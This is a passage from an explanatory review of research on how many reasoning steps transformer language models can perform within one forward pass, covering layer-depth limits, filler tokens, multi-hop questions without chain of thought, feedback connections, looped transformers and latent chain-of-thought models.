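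Other kinds of training also let models solve longer problems with the same layers. With Stepwise Internalization, which teaches written steps and then removes them, the 8-layer transformer solved six-step graphs perfectly when they had two branches. With more branches, it mostly failed beyond three steps. Xu and colleagues also cite a study by Saparov and colleagues in which small models trained on a mixture of short and long searches could search at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in one forward pass. A mixture lets a model learn the short search first and then extend it.

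Execution has limits too. On graphs longer than those in training, the models often picked a node on the correct branch but not the one next to the centre. This mistake made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. It could have either of two causes. The model may have started at the far end and run out of layers before it got back, or it may have learned to trace back exactly three steps and then stop.

The task resembles shuffled equations in that each step needs the result of the one before, and the model must find the right entry in the prompt each time. But each step only looks up a label that is already in the prompt, whereas an arithmetic step has to compute a new value, so carrying out a method may take more layers in arithmetic. Discovering a method should be easier in arithmetic, because language models' training data contains many one-step calculations, which are something like the short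 problems in Saparov's mixture.

### Do models use more layers for harder problems?

If models work through problems step by step, they should use higher layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this in Llama and Qwen models with a "depth score". They skipped one layer at a time, measured how much this changed the model's processing of later tokens, and took the average layer number weighted by these effects. A model that relies more on its upper layers gets a higher score.

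The score didn't rise with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, or with the number of hops in factual questions. Each difficulty level had 20 examples. The researchers also found that the layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correspond best to the layers at the same relative depth in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model seems to spread similar processing over more layers instead of adding steps.

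Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion with other measures. One of these locates a transition layer, above which a model mostly strengthens what is already in the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, this was layer 43 for everyday language questions and layer 46 for both grade-school and competition mathematics. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more layers either. They call their measures somewhat unstable. For example, one measure puts a small model's transition at layer 1 on one dataset and at layers 20 and 24 on the others.

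These averages are weak evidence about implicit reasoning, because each token of a written solution may require only a small step. Also, the depth score measures effects on later tokens, so it can miss calculations that happen entirely at the token where the model produces the answer.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this problem by requiring a one-token answer. Their prompts describe family relationships, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Each prompt has two to ten relationships to combine.

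In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Patching suggested that models generally use more layers to combine information from different tokens when the story is longer. The evidence was limited in the original models and clearer after fine-tuning. So at least some models adjust how they use their layers, although most small models showed little difference and did badly on the task.

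The upper layers also contribute more to reasoning than the averages suggest. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several models and found that the middle and upper layers were essential for reasoning, while the lower ones mattered most for retrieval. These results depended heavily on the model, task and measure.

Training seems to influence how a model uses its layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used higher layers. The effect was stronger when the models didn't have to predict the text of the questions, which is mostly unpredictable. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar arithmetic changed very little. These observations rest on a few examples that the researchers inspected by hand, but they suggest that ordinary transformers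 can learn to build one step on another, and that fine-tuning doesn't easily change how a model already trained on general text uses its layers.

### Why a changing order may need more layers

A defender of the late-result explanation can reply that the 12-layer GPT-2 succeeded on an unusually favourable task. The task's fixed order determines where each missing value will come from, so the model can prepare all the steps in parallel in its lowest layers. Each result then forms as early as possible, and the next step can use it immediately.

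When the order of the equations varies, the model must also find the right equation for each step. In reversed problems, as in Yu's, it must do nearly all of this at the last few token positions. Suppose that a calculation takes two layers, the first result appears at layer 2, and finding the next equation takes another two layers. A 12-layer model can then complete only three steps instead of six, and it would run short of layers in exactly the cases where Lin and colleagues found failures.

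Some theoretical work shows that order can matter. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, studied chains of simple links, such as 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 3 → 4. Under their rules, the longest chain that L attention layers can follow in one pass is between

2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps.

With three layers, this gives three to four steps, so whether a four-step chain fits depends on the order of its links.

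But the limit grows very quickly with the number of layers, because a model can join neighbouring links in parallel (1 → 2 and 2 → 3 become 1 → 3). With 12 layers, even the lower figure is 2,047 steps. Tian and colleagues assume that the hidden states are large enough to hold all this information, and their links require no arithmetic. Still, the order of the equations doesn't by itself make 12 layers too few for five steps; the model would also have to be learning an inefficient method.

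Lin and colleagues' own results give the reply some support. Starting from pretrained weights helped the 24-layer GPT-2 but not the 12-layer one, which could mean extra layers become useful once a model has a better starting point. But the 24-layer model also has larger hidden states, and even larger versions of GPT-2 brought no further gains.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The missing experiment would vary the number of layers and the training separately. Researchers could train models on shuffled equations, using, say, 8, 16 and 32 layers with hidden states of the same size. The problems would need enough subtracted variables, or a mix of addition and multiplication, to make chaining fail. Each model would learn either from long problems alone or from a mix of short and long ones, with several amounts of data and several random seeds.

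If layers are the limit, each model should stop improving at a certain number of steps however good its training is, and this number should rise with the number of layers. If learning is the limit, better training should raise the number of steps without any extra layers, and extra layers should do little without better training. Layers could also be the limit for problems of some lengths and learning for others. Lin and colleagues come close to testing this, but they enlarged the training set only for the 24-layer model. Training the 12-layer model on the larger set would show whether the gains needed the extra layers.

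A study of logical deduction shows why a test has to vary both the number of layers and the training. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models with 16 and 32 layers outperformed an 8-layer model only when training included an additional objective, which the paper calls corrective. This objective taught the models to use the extra layers. Without it, the researchers would have concluded that depth doesn't matter.

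Researchers could adapt Shi's test of two-hop questions to existing large models. They would take problems that a model gets wrong, such as "(3 + 4) × 5 =", and insert a hidden state that represents the intermediate result, 7, at different layers. If the model has too few layers, it should answer correctly when the 7 is inserted early but not when it is inserted late. If it has never learned to multiply a value it computed itself, it should answer incorrectly at whichever layer the 7 is inserted. The hidden state would have to come from another calculation that results in 7, because the hidden state for a written "7" may have a different form.

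## How many steps can recent models take without writing, and why do extra tokens help?

Outsiders can't insert hidden states into Claude or Gemini, so they have to test these models by varying the question. If intermediate results form too late, a model should be able to state a sum that it can't use in a further step. Claude Opus 4.5 fits this pattern. It correctly adds two numbers it recalls 86% of the time, but correctly names the element whose atomic number is such a sum only 7% of the time.

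However, recent models also do better when they receive extra tokens that add no serial depth. Some of their failures must therefore have a cause other than the problem needing more serial steps than their layers can perform.

### Two, three and four hops

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions that they had to answer immediately. One two-hop question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asked for the state flower of the US state that was number (the age at which Pushkin died) to join the union. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its state flower is goldenrod.

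Balesni and colleagues call the evidence from older two-hop studies mixed, partly because models could answer some questions from memorised associations. Greenblatt therefore chained unrelated facts and chose question types with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

Models scored best with filler tokens, which are irrelevant tokens placed between the problem and the answer. These tests used the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

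| Model | Two hops | Two hops, no filler | Three hops | Three hops, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | – | 3.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 46% | 34% | 18% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell more steeply than we would expect if each extra hop only added its own risk of error. Its three-hop score was 0.57 times its two-hop score, and the same ratio again would give about 19% at four hops. The layer budget predicts a sudden drop, although the four-hop questions also combine different kinds of facts.

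Google doesn't let users switch off the Gemini model's reasoning, so Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and counted any response with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that unreported reasoning significantly inflated its scores at a bit less than 10%. The four-hop results are evidence against this, since these questions are easy for a model that reasons first. Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of them right that way.

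### Adding two facts, then using the sum

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing, and he proposed two test questions. The easier one is to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts.

The harder question is which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got this wrong in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler tokens and 80% with them.

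Greenblatt then generated 300 questions of each kind, using ages at death, atomic numbers and trivia such as the number of plays Shakespeare wrote.

| Model | Extra tokens | States the sum | Names the element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Question given five times | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Filler, counting to 300 | 89.0% | 36.0% |

Like "(3 + 4) × 5 =", the element questions require the model to compute a sum and use the result in a second step. The second step is easy by itself. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops in the multi-hop set right, and these include naming an element from its atomic number. If the two steps succeeded or failed independently, the model should name the right element about 85% of the time.

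The late-result explanation accounts for the drop well. The model has to recall two numbers before it can add them, so the sum should form even later than in "76 + 6 =". In Llama 3 8B, even a single calculation produces its result only in the upper half of the layers. Shi found that a bridge entity inserted in the upper half mostly came too late for a model to look up a fact about it. If Opus 4.5 works similarly, the 82 appears when few layers remain in which the model can still recall "lead".

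### Other causes of the drop

The facts being added probably aren't the cause. The element questions don't include atomic numbers among the numbers to add, but Opus 4.5 scored 85.1% on sums of an atomic number and an age, almost exactly its overall score. Sums used to identify an element also can't exceed 118, which should make them easier, if anything.

A more serious difference is that a number is easier to output than to use. If the tokenizer splits "82" into digits, the model can write the 8 and then use another forward pass to work out the 2, but it needs both digits before it can start writing "lead". Even if 82 is one token, it only has to score higher than 81 and 83 at the last layer. If the sum comes from many rough heuristics, as in Llama 3 8B, the hidden state may favour 82 without ruling out 81 and 83. That would be enough to produce the right sum, but it would be a poor basis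 for looking up an element.

Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes on longer sums suggest that it often has a rough value. When it had to add six recalled facts, with a median answer of 288, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct one. This would still count as a late result, because the exact value would exist only at the very end.

The model may also lack a suitable procedure. Its upper layers may not store the list of elements, or the 82 it has computed may have a different form from an 82 in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch for names.

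One of Greenblatt's other tests comes close to a control. It used two-hop questions about better-known facts, in which the model had to recall a single number and use it, without any addition, to identify an element or a US state. Opus 4 got 52% of these right with filler tokens, so a closely related model can often use a number it hasn't written to look something up. That makes it less likely that the upper layers lack the necessary facts. But the two models differ, and a sum may have a less usable form than a recalled number.

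The question "What element has atomic number 76 + 6?" would help to separate these possibilities. It needs the same addition and lookup, but the model doesn't have to recall anything first, so it should compute 82 several layers earlier. If Opus 4.5 names lead and does equally well on other sums, it can use a number it has computed, and the timing is more likely to be the problem. If it still fails, the form of the number or the missing procedure is a better explanation. The test should include pairs such as 47 + 38 to detect models that have memorised small sums.

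Another control would list the elements in the prompt, so that the model could look up the answer even if its upper layers didn't store it. Greenblatt did this for multi-hop questions by giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year. When he also repeated the tables and the problem, the model got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

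Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers for questions of this length when it can match strings instead of recalling facts. But it may not have followed the hops in order. While reading a table of laureates' birthdays, it could look up each laureate's year in the previous table and store a direct link from year to birthday. That would leave fewer steps to do when it reached the question.

### Facts side by side and facts in sequence

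A four-hop question requires four facts, so a model might fail because of the number of facts rather than the need to recall them in order. Greenblatt tested this by asking models to add several numbers recalled from memory, such as Lord Byron's age at death plus the number of symphonies Bruckner composed plus a third number.

These facts don't depend on each other, so the model can recall them all in the same layers. Adding them needn't take many layers either, since Llama 3 8B adds three numbers in about the same layers as two. The number of steps the model must do in sequence therefore hardly grows with the number of facts, whereas every hop in a multi-hop question adds to it.

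Models did better on sums of N facts than on questions with N hops, as they should if serial depth matters. But the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. He thought models might get about half of the five-fact sums right, but they got fewer.

Models therefore have trouble with many facts even when depth shouldn't be an obstacle. Gemini 3 Pro's totals for three and four facts tended to be too low, and Greenblatt suggests that it sometimes skips a number, which could happen no matter how early each number formed. Filler tokens helped substantially with these sums, presumably because they gave the model more positions in which to recall and combine the facts.

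### Why filler tokens add no serial depth

Filler tokens add positions but no layers, so no number of them can lengthen the longest chain of dependent operations. Suppose a hundred filler tokens follow "(3 + 4) × 5 =". If the 7 forms in a late layer, the filler positions can use it only in the layers after that, just as "=" can. A written "7" would bring the result back to the first layer, but the filler can't because the user fixed its text in advance.

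Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute in parallel, which it can sometimes use to shorten the chain of steps. For instance, while the model is still computing a sum that it will multiply by 5, three filler positions could compute 6 × 5, 7 × 5 and 8 × 5. Once the sum turns out to be 7, the last position only has to select 7 × 5, which may take fewer layers than multiplying. Filler leaves L (the number of layers) unchanged but may lower r (the layer at which the first result is readable) or d (the layers each further step takes). It is unknown whether language models work this way.

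Repeating the problem also gives a model access to the entire problem throughout the second copy, so it can start on the relevant operation at any position there, whatever order the information came in. This should help most when the necessary information comes last, as in Yu's reversed equations.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) states the limit formally. A single forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of simple counting gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Adding filler makes the circuit wider, but the model is still limited to TC⁰ if the amount of filler stays within the same kind of growth limit. A long enough chain of thought can solve problems outside TC⁰.

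Problems thought to lie outside TC⁰ include composing long series of permutations and evaluating Boolean formulas, which are nested expressions of true and false values. The theory rules out filler as a general replacement for written steps. But it concerns problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't determine how many operations fit into a particular model's layers.

### Tasks where filler helps

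Within that limit, filler can let a model solve a task it otherwise fails. Pfau and colleagues trained small 4-layer models to decide whether a list of number strings contains three whose digits at each place add up to a multiple of 10. The models learned this with or without filler when the list had six items. With twelve items, they reached 100% accuracy with dots as filler but only 66% without filler, even after five times as much training.

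Twelve items form 66 pairs and 220 triples. With filler dots, the model can add one pair at each dot, check at every dot in the next layer whether a third item cancels the sum, and check at the last token whether there was a match at any dot. Because it handles the pairs in parallel, the model needs only a few sequential steps.

In another task, the last token of the input shows how all the earlier digits have been altered, so a model can't do the useful computation while it reads them. Filler that repeated the input raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, close to the 95.1% reached with written steps. Repeating the input resembles giving a model the same arithmetic problem twice.

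The models had difficulty learning to use the dots. When the training data contained only dots and answers, accuracy on the task with triples stayed at about 71%. In eight of nine runs, training on written steps that depend on one another didn't help either. The models needed examples whose written steps could all be done in parallel. Since ordinary text contains few such examples, Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no gain.

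### Extra tokens in large models

More recent models do benefit from extra tokens, without any publicly known special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and a set of generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The earliest model to show a measurable benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

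| Model | Competition maths, plain | With filler | Given five times | Arithmetic, plain | With filler | Given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

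Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell with filler, perhaps because the model more often started to reason, which counted as a wrong answer. For Opus 4.5, it didn't matter whether the filler was numbers, dots or lorem ipsum.

A reader asked whether the longer prompt might help only by signaling that the answer should be correct. Greenblatt then told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow but left it out, and the model scored 45.8% on the competition problems, about the same as without filler. When he included the filler but didn't explain it, the model scored 50.4%, so the improvement comes from the tokens themselves.

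The arithmetic problems are a demanding test of implicit reasoning. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where "//" means division rounded down to a whole number. Five of its six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. A model could merge the subtractions at the end, but the multiplication, the division and the second multiplication have to come in that order. Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of the set without any extra tokens, so it can hardly be limited to two operations.

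However, expressions with six operations can have a serial depth from three to six, and the overall score doesn't show whether the model mainly solved the shallow ones. Sorting the existing results by serial depth would show this and would be an easy way to test the late-result explanation.

### What the gains say about depth

If a model solves a problem with filler but not without it, the problem has a solution that fits into the model's layers. Filler raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic score by 12 points, equal to about a fifth of its failures. The gain on competition problems was equal to about a tenth of its failures. The clearest case is Gemini 3 Pro, which improved from 20% to 80% on the question about lead, so it evidently has enough layers to recall Euler's age, add 6 and find the element.

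Depth may still have contributed to these failures, since without filler the model might have had to use a method with more sequential steps and run out of layers. Greenblatt notes that filler can't remove the limit set by the number of layers, but it can still help with very serial problems. When filler repairs a failure, more layers or more room for parallel computation can each make up for a lack of the other, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the cause.

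The failures that remain after repeating the problem are more likely to come from a shortage of layers. Opus 4.5's arithmetic score reached 59.9% with five copies of each problem and was still 59.9% with forty, so something other than a lack of room for parallel computation stops it from solving the other 40%. It may have too few layers to do the steps in sequence, or it may never have learned the procedure.

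### GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with an instruction to answer on the first token. According to the post, none of the about 71,000 responses used hidden reasoning tokens.

Astra got 77.1% of a set of competition problems right without filler tokens. The set is labelled "ryan_math" and appears to be nearly the same as Greenblatt's, on which Opus 4.5 got 45%. Some of Astra's lead could come from memorisation, since Greenblatt thinks most of his problems occur somewhere in models' training text. With 500 filler tokens, Astra's score rose by 12.4 points. So even this much stronger model had lacked enough parallel computation for many problems it had enough layers to solve.

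Filler helped less on "hash", one of the tasks that require serial reasoning, according to the post. Astra scored 20.4% on it, and filler added at most 4.5 points. This is consistent with the argument that filler adds no serial depth, but one task is weak evidence.

Astra also answered all 1,000 questions in an "n-hop lookup" task, with up to ten hops. If the prompt supplies the links, as the name suggests, this task is comparable to Greenblatt's test with tables rather than his questions about recalled facts. A model could also join neighbouring links in parallel and cover ten hops in four rounds. The 37 benchmarks don't include the comparison between stating a sum and naming an element, so they don't show whether Astra can use a late sum where Opus 4.5 could not. The scores also don't show how many layers the computation passes through, counting each repeat if the model runs any layers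 more than once.

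## What happens when late results are fed back to early layers?

If a model fails at "(3 + 4) × 5 =" only because the 7 forms too late, a path from its later layers back to its earlier ones should fix the problem. Back-patching adds such a path by hand to a model that has never learned to use one. Researchers have also built the path into models and trained them with it.

Models that feed late results back to early layers usually do better, so some failures probably happen because results form too late to be used. But language models improve only modestly on multi-step arithmetic, and their intermediate results seldom form one after another. A model also has to learn how to use the extra depth.

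### From one token's upper layers to a later token's lower layers

Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, added feedback connections to three existing language models. A connection takes a token's hidden state after an upper layer s, multiplies it by a trained matrix D, and adds the result to the next token's hidden state after a lower layer l:

new state after layer l at token i = usual state + α × D(state after layer s at token i − 1)

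The matrix starts at zero, so at first the model behaves as before. The factor α, usually 100, sets the strength of the signal. A connection can't lead back to the same token, because layer l's input would then depend on its own output.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 45 connections run from layers 14–30 back to layers 7–23. A result that forms at layer 30 can re-enter at layer 7 of a later token and pass through another 23 layers. This can happen repeatedly, so the longest chain of operations grows with the length of the prompt.

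Feeding late results back slows training, because the model can no longer process all the tokens of a text at once. To save time, most experiments sent each state four tokens ahead instead of one. In "(3 + 4) × 5 =", the state at ")" would then arrive just after the "=". The prompts in the study continue with the word "Answer", so the model can still use the state there.

Tang and Lu fine-tuned each model with and without the connections on three tasks, all without written steps. One was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In another, the model had to give the value, modulo 10, of expressions with up to 30 single-digit numbers, such as "(−(3 + −(1)) × 4 × (8 + 2 + 9))". In the parity task, it had to determine whether a string of up to 70 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s.

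| Model | GSM8K | Arithmetic expressions | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% → 8.3% | 38.2% → 42.7% | 92.9% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9% → 24.8% | 48.3% → 51.9% | 89.4% → 100% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.9% → 20.3% | 36.1% → 45.8% | 53.8% → 100% |

The parity results fit the prediction best. Qwen was hardly better than guessing without the connections, but with them it can track whether the count so far is odd and pass that along the string. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on strings of at most 10 digits with connections between neighbouring tokens, stayed perfect on strings of up to 30 digits, while the ordinary model got much worse.

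On the arithmetic expressions, the models with feedback failed only 7% to 15% less often than the ordinary models. The 8B model's 0.9-point gain on GSM8K could be noise, since Tang and Lu report no repeated runs. Written steps help far more. An ordinary Llama 3.2 1B reached 36.5% on GSM8K when it was given a solution written by a model of the same size before answering.

### Do the connections help by adding depth?

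Extra parameters don't explain the gains. Tang and Lu froze the original weights and trained small additions to them, which they made larger in the ordinary models to compensate for the missing connections. For Llama 3.2 1B, the ordinary version had 98.6 million trainable parameters and the connected one had 91.9 million. Both versions trained on the same examples.

Varying how many tokens ahead each state is sent partly tests whether depth matters, because longer jumps leave fewer passes through the layers without changing the number of parameters. On the arithmetic expressions, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 42.7% with jumps of four tokens to 41.5% with eight and 38.8% with sixteen, close to the ordinary model's 38.2%. We would expect this drop if depth matters, but longer jumps also deliver older information, which could also lower accuracy. And when the signal was weaker (α = 1), parity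 accuracy was about 99% at every distance.

A better control would add connections of the same size from a lower layer to a higher one at the next token. They would add the same extra route between tokens without increasing depth.

The researchers also tried a sparser form of feedback. They took the model's prediction of the next token, averaged the input vectors of all candidate tokens, weighted by probability, and mixed a tenth of this average into the next input. This created a path from the model's last layer to its first, but accuracy on the arithmetic expressions was 38.0%, no better than without feedback. Accuracy on parity rose from 92.9% to 96.5%.

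A likely reason is that the prediction doesn't contain the intermediate result. After "(3 + 4)", the model predicts an operator, so the average mostly represents "×" or "+" rather than 7. Feeding that average back to the lower layers is of little use if it doesn't include the 7. Tang and Lu conclude that dense connections are critical, but their dense and sparse versions also differ in strength, in the layers they connect, and in whether a trained matrix transforms the signal. A single trained connection between two middle layers would test more directly whether density matters.

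The accuracy figures come from sampling at temperature 1, so the model picks each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. A model can therefore score higher by becoming more confident in answers it already preferred. With the connections, Qwen3 1.7B gave negligible probability to an average of 5.3 of the ten digits, compared with 2.5 without them. Knowing whether the value is even or odd rules out five digits, and working that out resembles the parity task. So part of the gain may come from a simpler calculation than the full expression requires.

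Patching the connections, with a control for problems that share a sum, would show whether they carry intermediate results.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs the tokens through a block of layers and then feeds the output back into the same block. If the 7 forms in the last layer of one loop, the first layer can use it in the next loop. Looping adds depth without more parameters, and every procedure in the block can be used again in each loop.

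*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) separated depth from parameter count by comparing looped models with ordinary ones that had either the same number of parameters or the same depth. All the models had to answer directly. One task was to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. The other used linked definitions such as "K = I + J + F", with up to four levels of dependence. Values were modulo 7, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

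| Distinct layers | 32 numbers, run once | 32 numbers, looped to depth 12 | Linked definitions, run once | Linked definitions, looped to depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 24.5% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 99.5% | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 96.6% | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 8 | – | – | 73.2% | – |
| 12 | 100% | – | – | – |

One layer run 12 times does almost as well as 12 different layers with 12 times the parameters. The shallow models therefore failed because they lacked depth, not parameters. On the linked definitions, however, accuracy stays near 73% from four to eight layers, so something other than lack of depth causes most of the remaining errors.

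Running many loops can help a model solve harder problems. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) reports that a looped model's accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles kept rising until about 64 loops.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text. A 12-layer model run twice got 34.3% on maths word problems, compared with 26.7% when run once and 29.3% for a 24-layer model. On factual questions asked without a source text, it got 9.3%, compared with 11.2% for the 24-layer model. Storing facts seems to depend more on parameters, while arithmetic benefits more from depth.

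Depth can't be the whole reason, since the looped model beat an ordinary model of equal depth at maths. In another experiment, the researchers kept all 24 layers separate but rewarded the model for making successive blocks of four layers similar. Its score on the maths problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, although other block sizes helped less. Similar blocks may help because a procedure learned in the lower layers then also exists higher up.

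Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found a sharper difference on two-hop questions about invented facts. They compared an ordinary 8-layer model with a 4-layer model run twice. On questions combining facts seen only separately in training, the ordinary model failed at the second hop, as ordinary models had in earlier studies, but the looped model learned to answer them after very long training. Both models applied eight layers in total, so a shortage of layers can't explain the difference.

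### What probing found in Huginn

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced Huginn-3.5B, a larger looped model with two opening layers, a block of four layers that it can repeat, and two closing layers. After 180 billion tokens of training, it solved about 10% of GSM8K problems with written steps, and a version trained without repeating the block solved about 2%.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether Huginn also does steps internally. They gave it 2,000 problems with three single-digit numbers, such as "(9 + 8) * 2", and told it to answer immediately. With 16 loops, each token passes through 68 layers, yet Huginn got only 19% right. Llama 3.2 3B, with 28 layers, got about half of a similar set right. The problem sets and the models' training differ, but a shortage of layers can hardly explain Huginn's result.

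Lu and colleagues analysed 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single-digit numbers. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should favour 6 first and 7 some loops later. Instead, the intermediate result and the answer both moved up the ranking in the first few loops, with the answer generally ahead. Around the sixth loop the order reversed in most examples, which the researchers suggest could be a sign that the model re-evaluates the answer.

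The evidence is hard to interpret because the result depends on the decoding method. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "unity", but when Lu and colleagues decoded the same hidden states by passing them through Huginn's two closing layers, they got digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and decoding through the closing layers didn't. They therefore chose the most readable layer for each method.

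They also examined only the last token and did no activation patching, and they say that their results don't rule out subtler step-by-step reasoning.

More loops barely helped with longer problems. Without written steps, Huginn's GSM8K accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, then stayed level up to 256. With written steps, accuracy was 25% or 38%, depending on how strict the scoring was.

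*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that many looped models settle into a cycle in which each loop passes through the same states as the one before, after which further loops add nothing. It also found that each loop goes through the same stages as the full depth of an ordinary model. If so, each loop could in principle perform a new operation on the previous loop's result, but Huginn doesn't seem to have learned to use its loops this way.

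### Feedback through a shared cache

A technique for saving memory can also give looped models a path between tokens. When a model processes a token, it caches the information that attention will later read from it. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes, a standard cache has an entry for every layer in every loop, so it grows with the number of loops.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* limits the cache to a fixed number of slots. With 16 slots, a token's 17th loop overwrites what its first loop stored. A later token's first loop then reads the late result from the earlier token's 17th loop. As in Turbo Connection, serial depth can therefore grow with the number of tokens, even if the number of loops per token is limited.

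Sharing the cache didn't lower Huginn's score on a conversation benchmark, even though the model had no special training for it. In another test, starting each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of a random one made the model settle one or two loops sooner on average. These tests don't show whether Huginn can use either path to carry an intermediate result in arithmetic.

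### Hidden states in place of words

Some models keep the sequence of a chain of thought but replace its words with hidden states. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model's top-layer hidden state becomes the input at the next position, and this repeats several times before the model answers. CODI, from 2025, trains one model both as a teacher that writes out the steps and as a student that produces a fixed number of hidden "thoughts" instead. Training makes the student's state just before the answer more similar to the teacher's.

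In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained small CODI models, usually with three layers and six thoughts, on a task with known intermediate results. Each step multiplies the current value by the next number and adds 1, modulo 50. Starting from 3, the numbers 4 and 5 give 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which is 16 modulo 50.

In two-step problems, the model computed the intermediate result, such as the 13, and used it. Liang and Pan swapped in hidden states from problems with the same last number but a different intermediate result. The model then gave the other problem's answer in 90% of cases when the swap was made just before the first thought, and in 80% when it was made at the first thought. By the fifth thought, the swap had almost no effect.

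Another experiment shows what the feedback contributes. A probe could read the 13 just before the first thought, but only after the second of the three layers. When the researchers blocked the answer position from reading this position and all the thoughts, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Restoring access only to the position before the thoughts gave 4.9%, while restoring it only to the first thought gave 87%. The late-result explanation fits this well. The 13 forms too late to be useful at the position before the thoughts, but feedback makes it available from the lowest layer at the first thought. The model may also simply have learned to look for results among the thoughts.

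With three steps, both intermediate results appeared in most training runs. With four or more, the process was cut short, and the researchers could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate results. In a seven-step problem, for example, the results of the fifth and sixth steps appeared in order, but the earlier ones didn't.

The task allows this shortcut because multiplying modulo 50 can erase information about earlier results. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible values. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50 and erase some information. A model can therefore often get the answer by summarizing the early steps roughly and calculating only the last few exactly. With a prime modulus, no nonzero multiplier erases information, so the model has to keep track of the whole chain. The table gives accuracy for 3-layer models on problems with up to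 31 steps.

| Modulus | No steps | Hidden thoughts (CODI) | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | 5.3% | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 47 (prime) | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 48 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 50 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |

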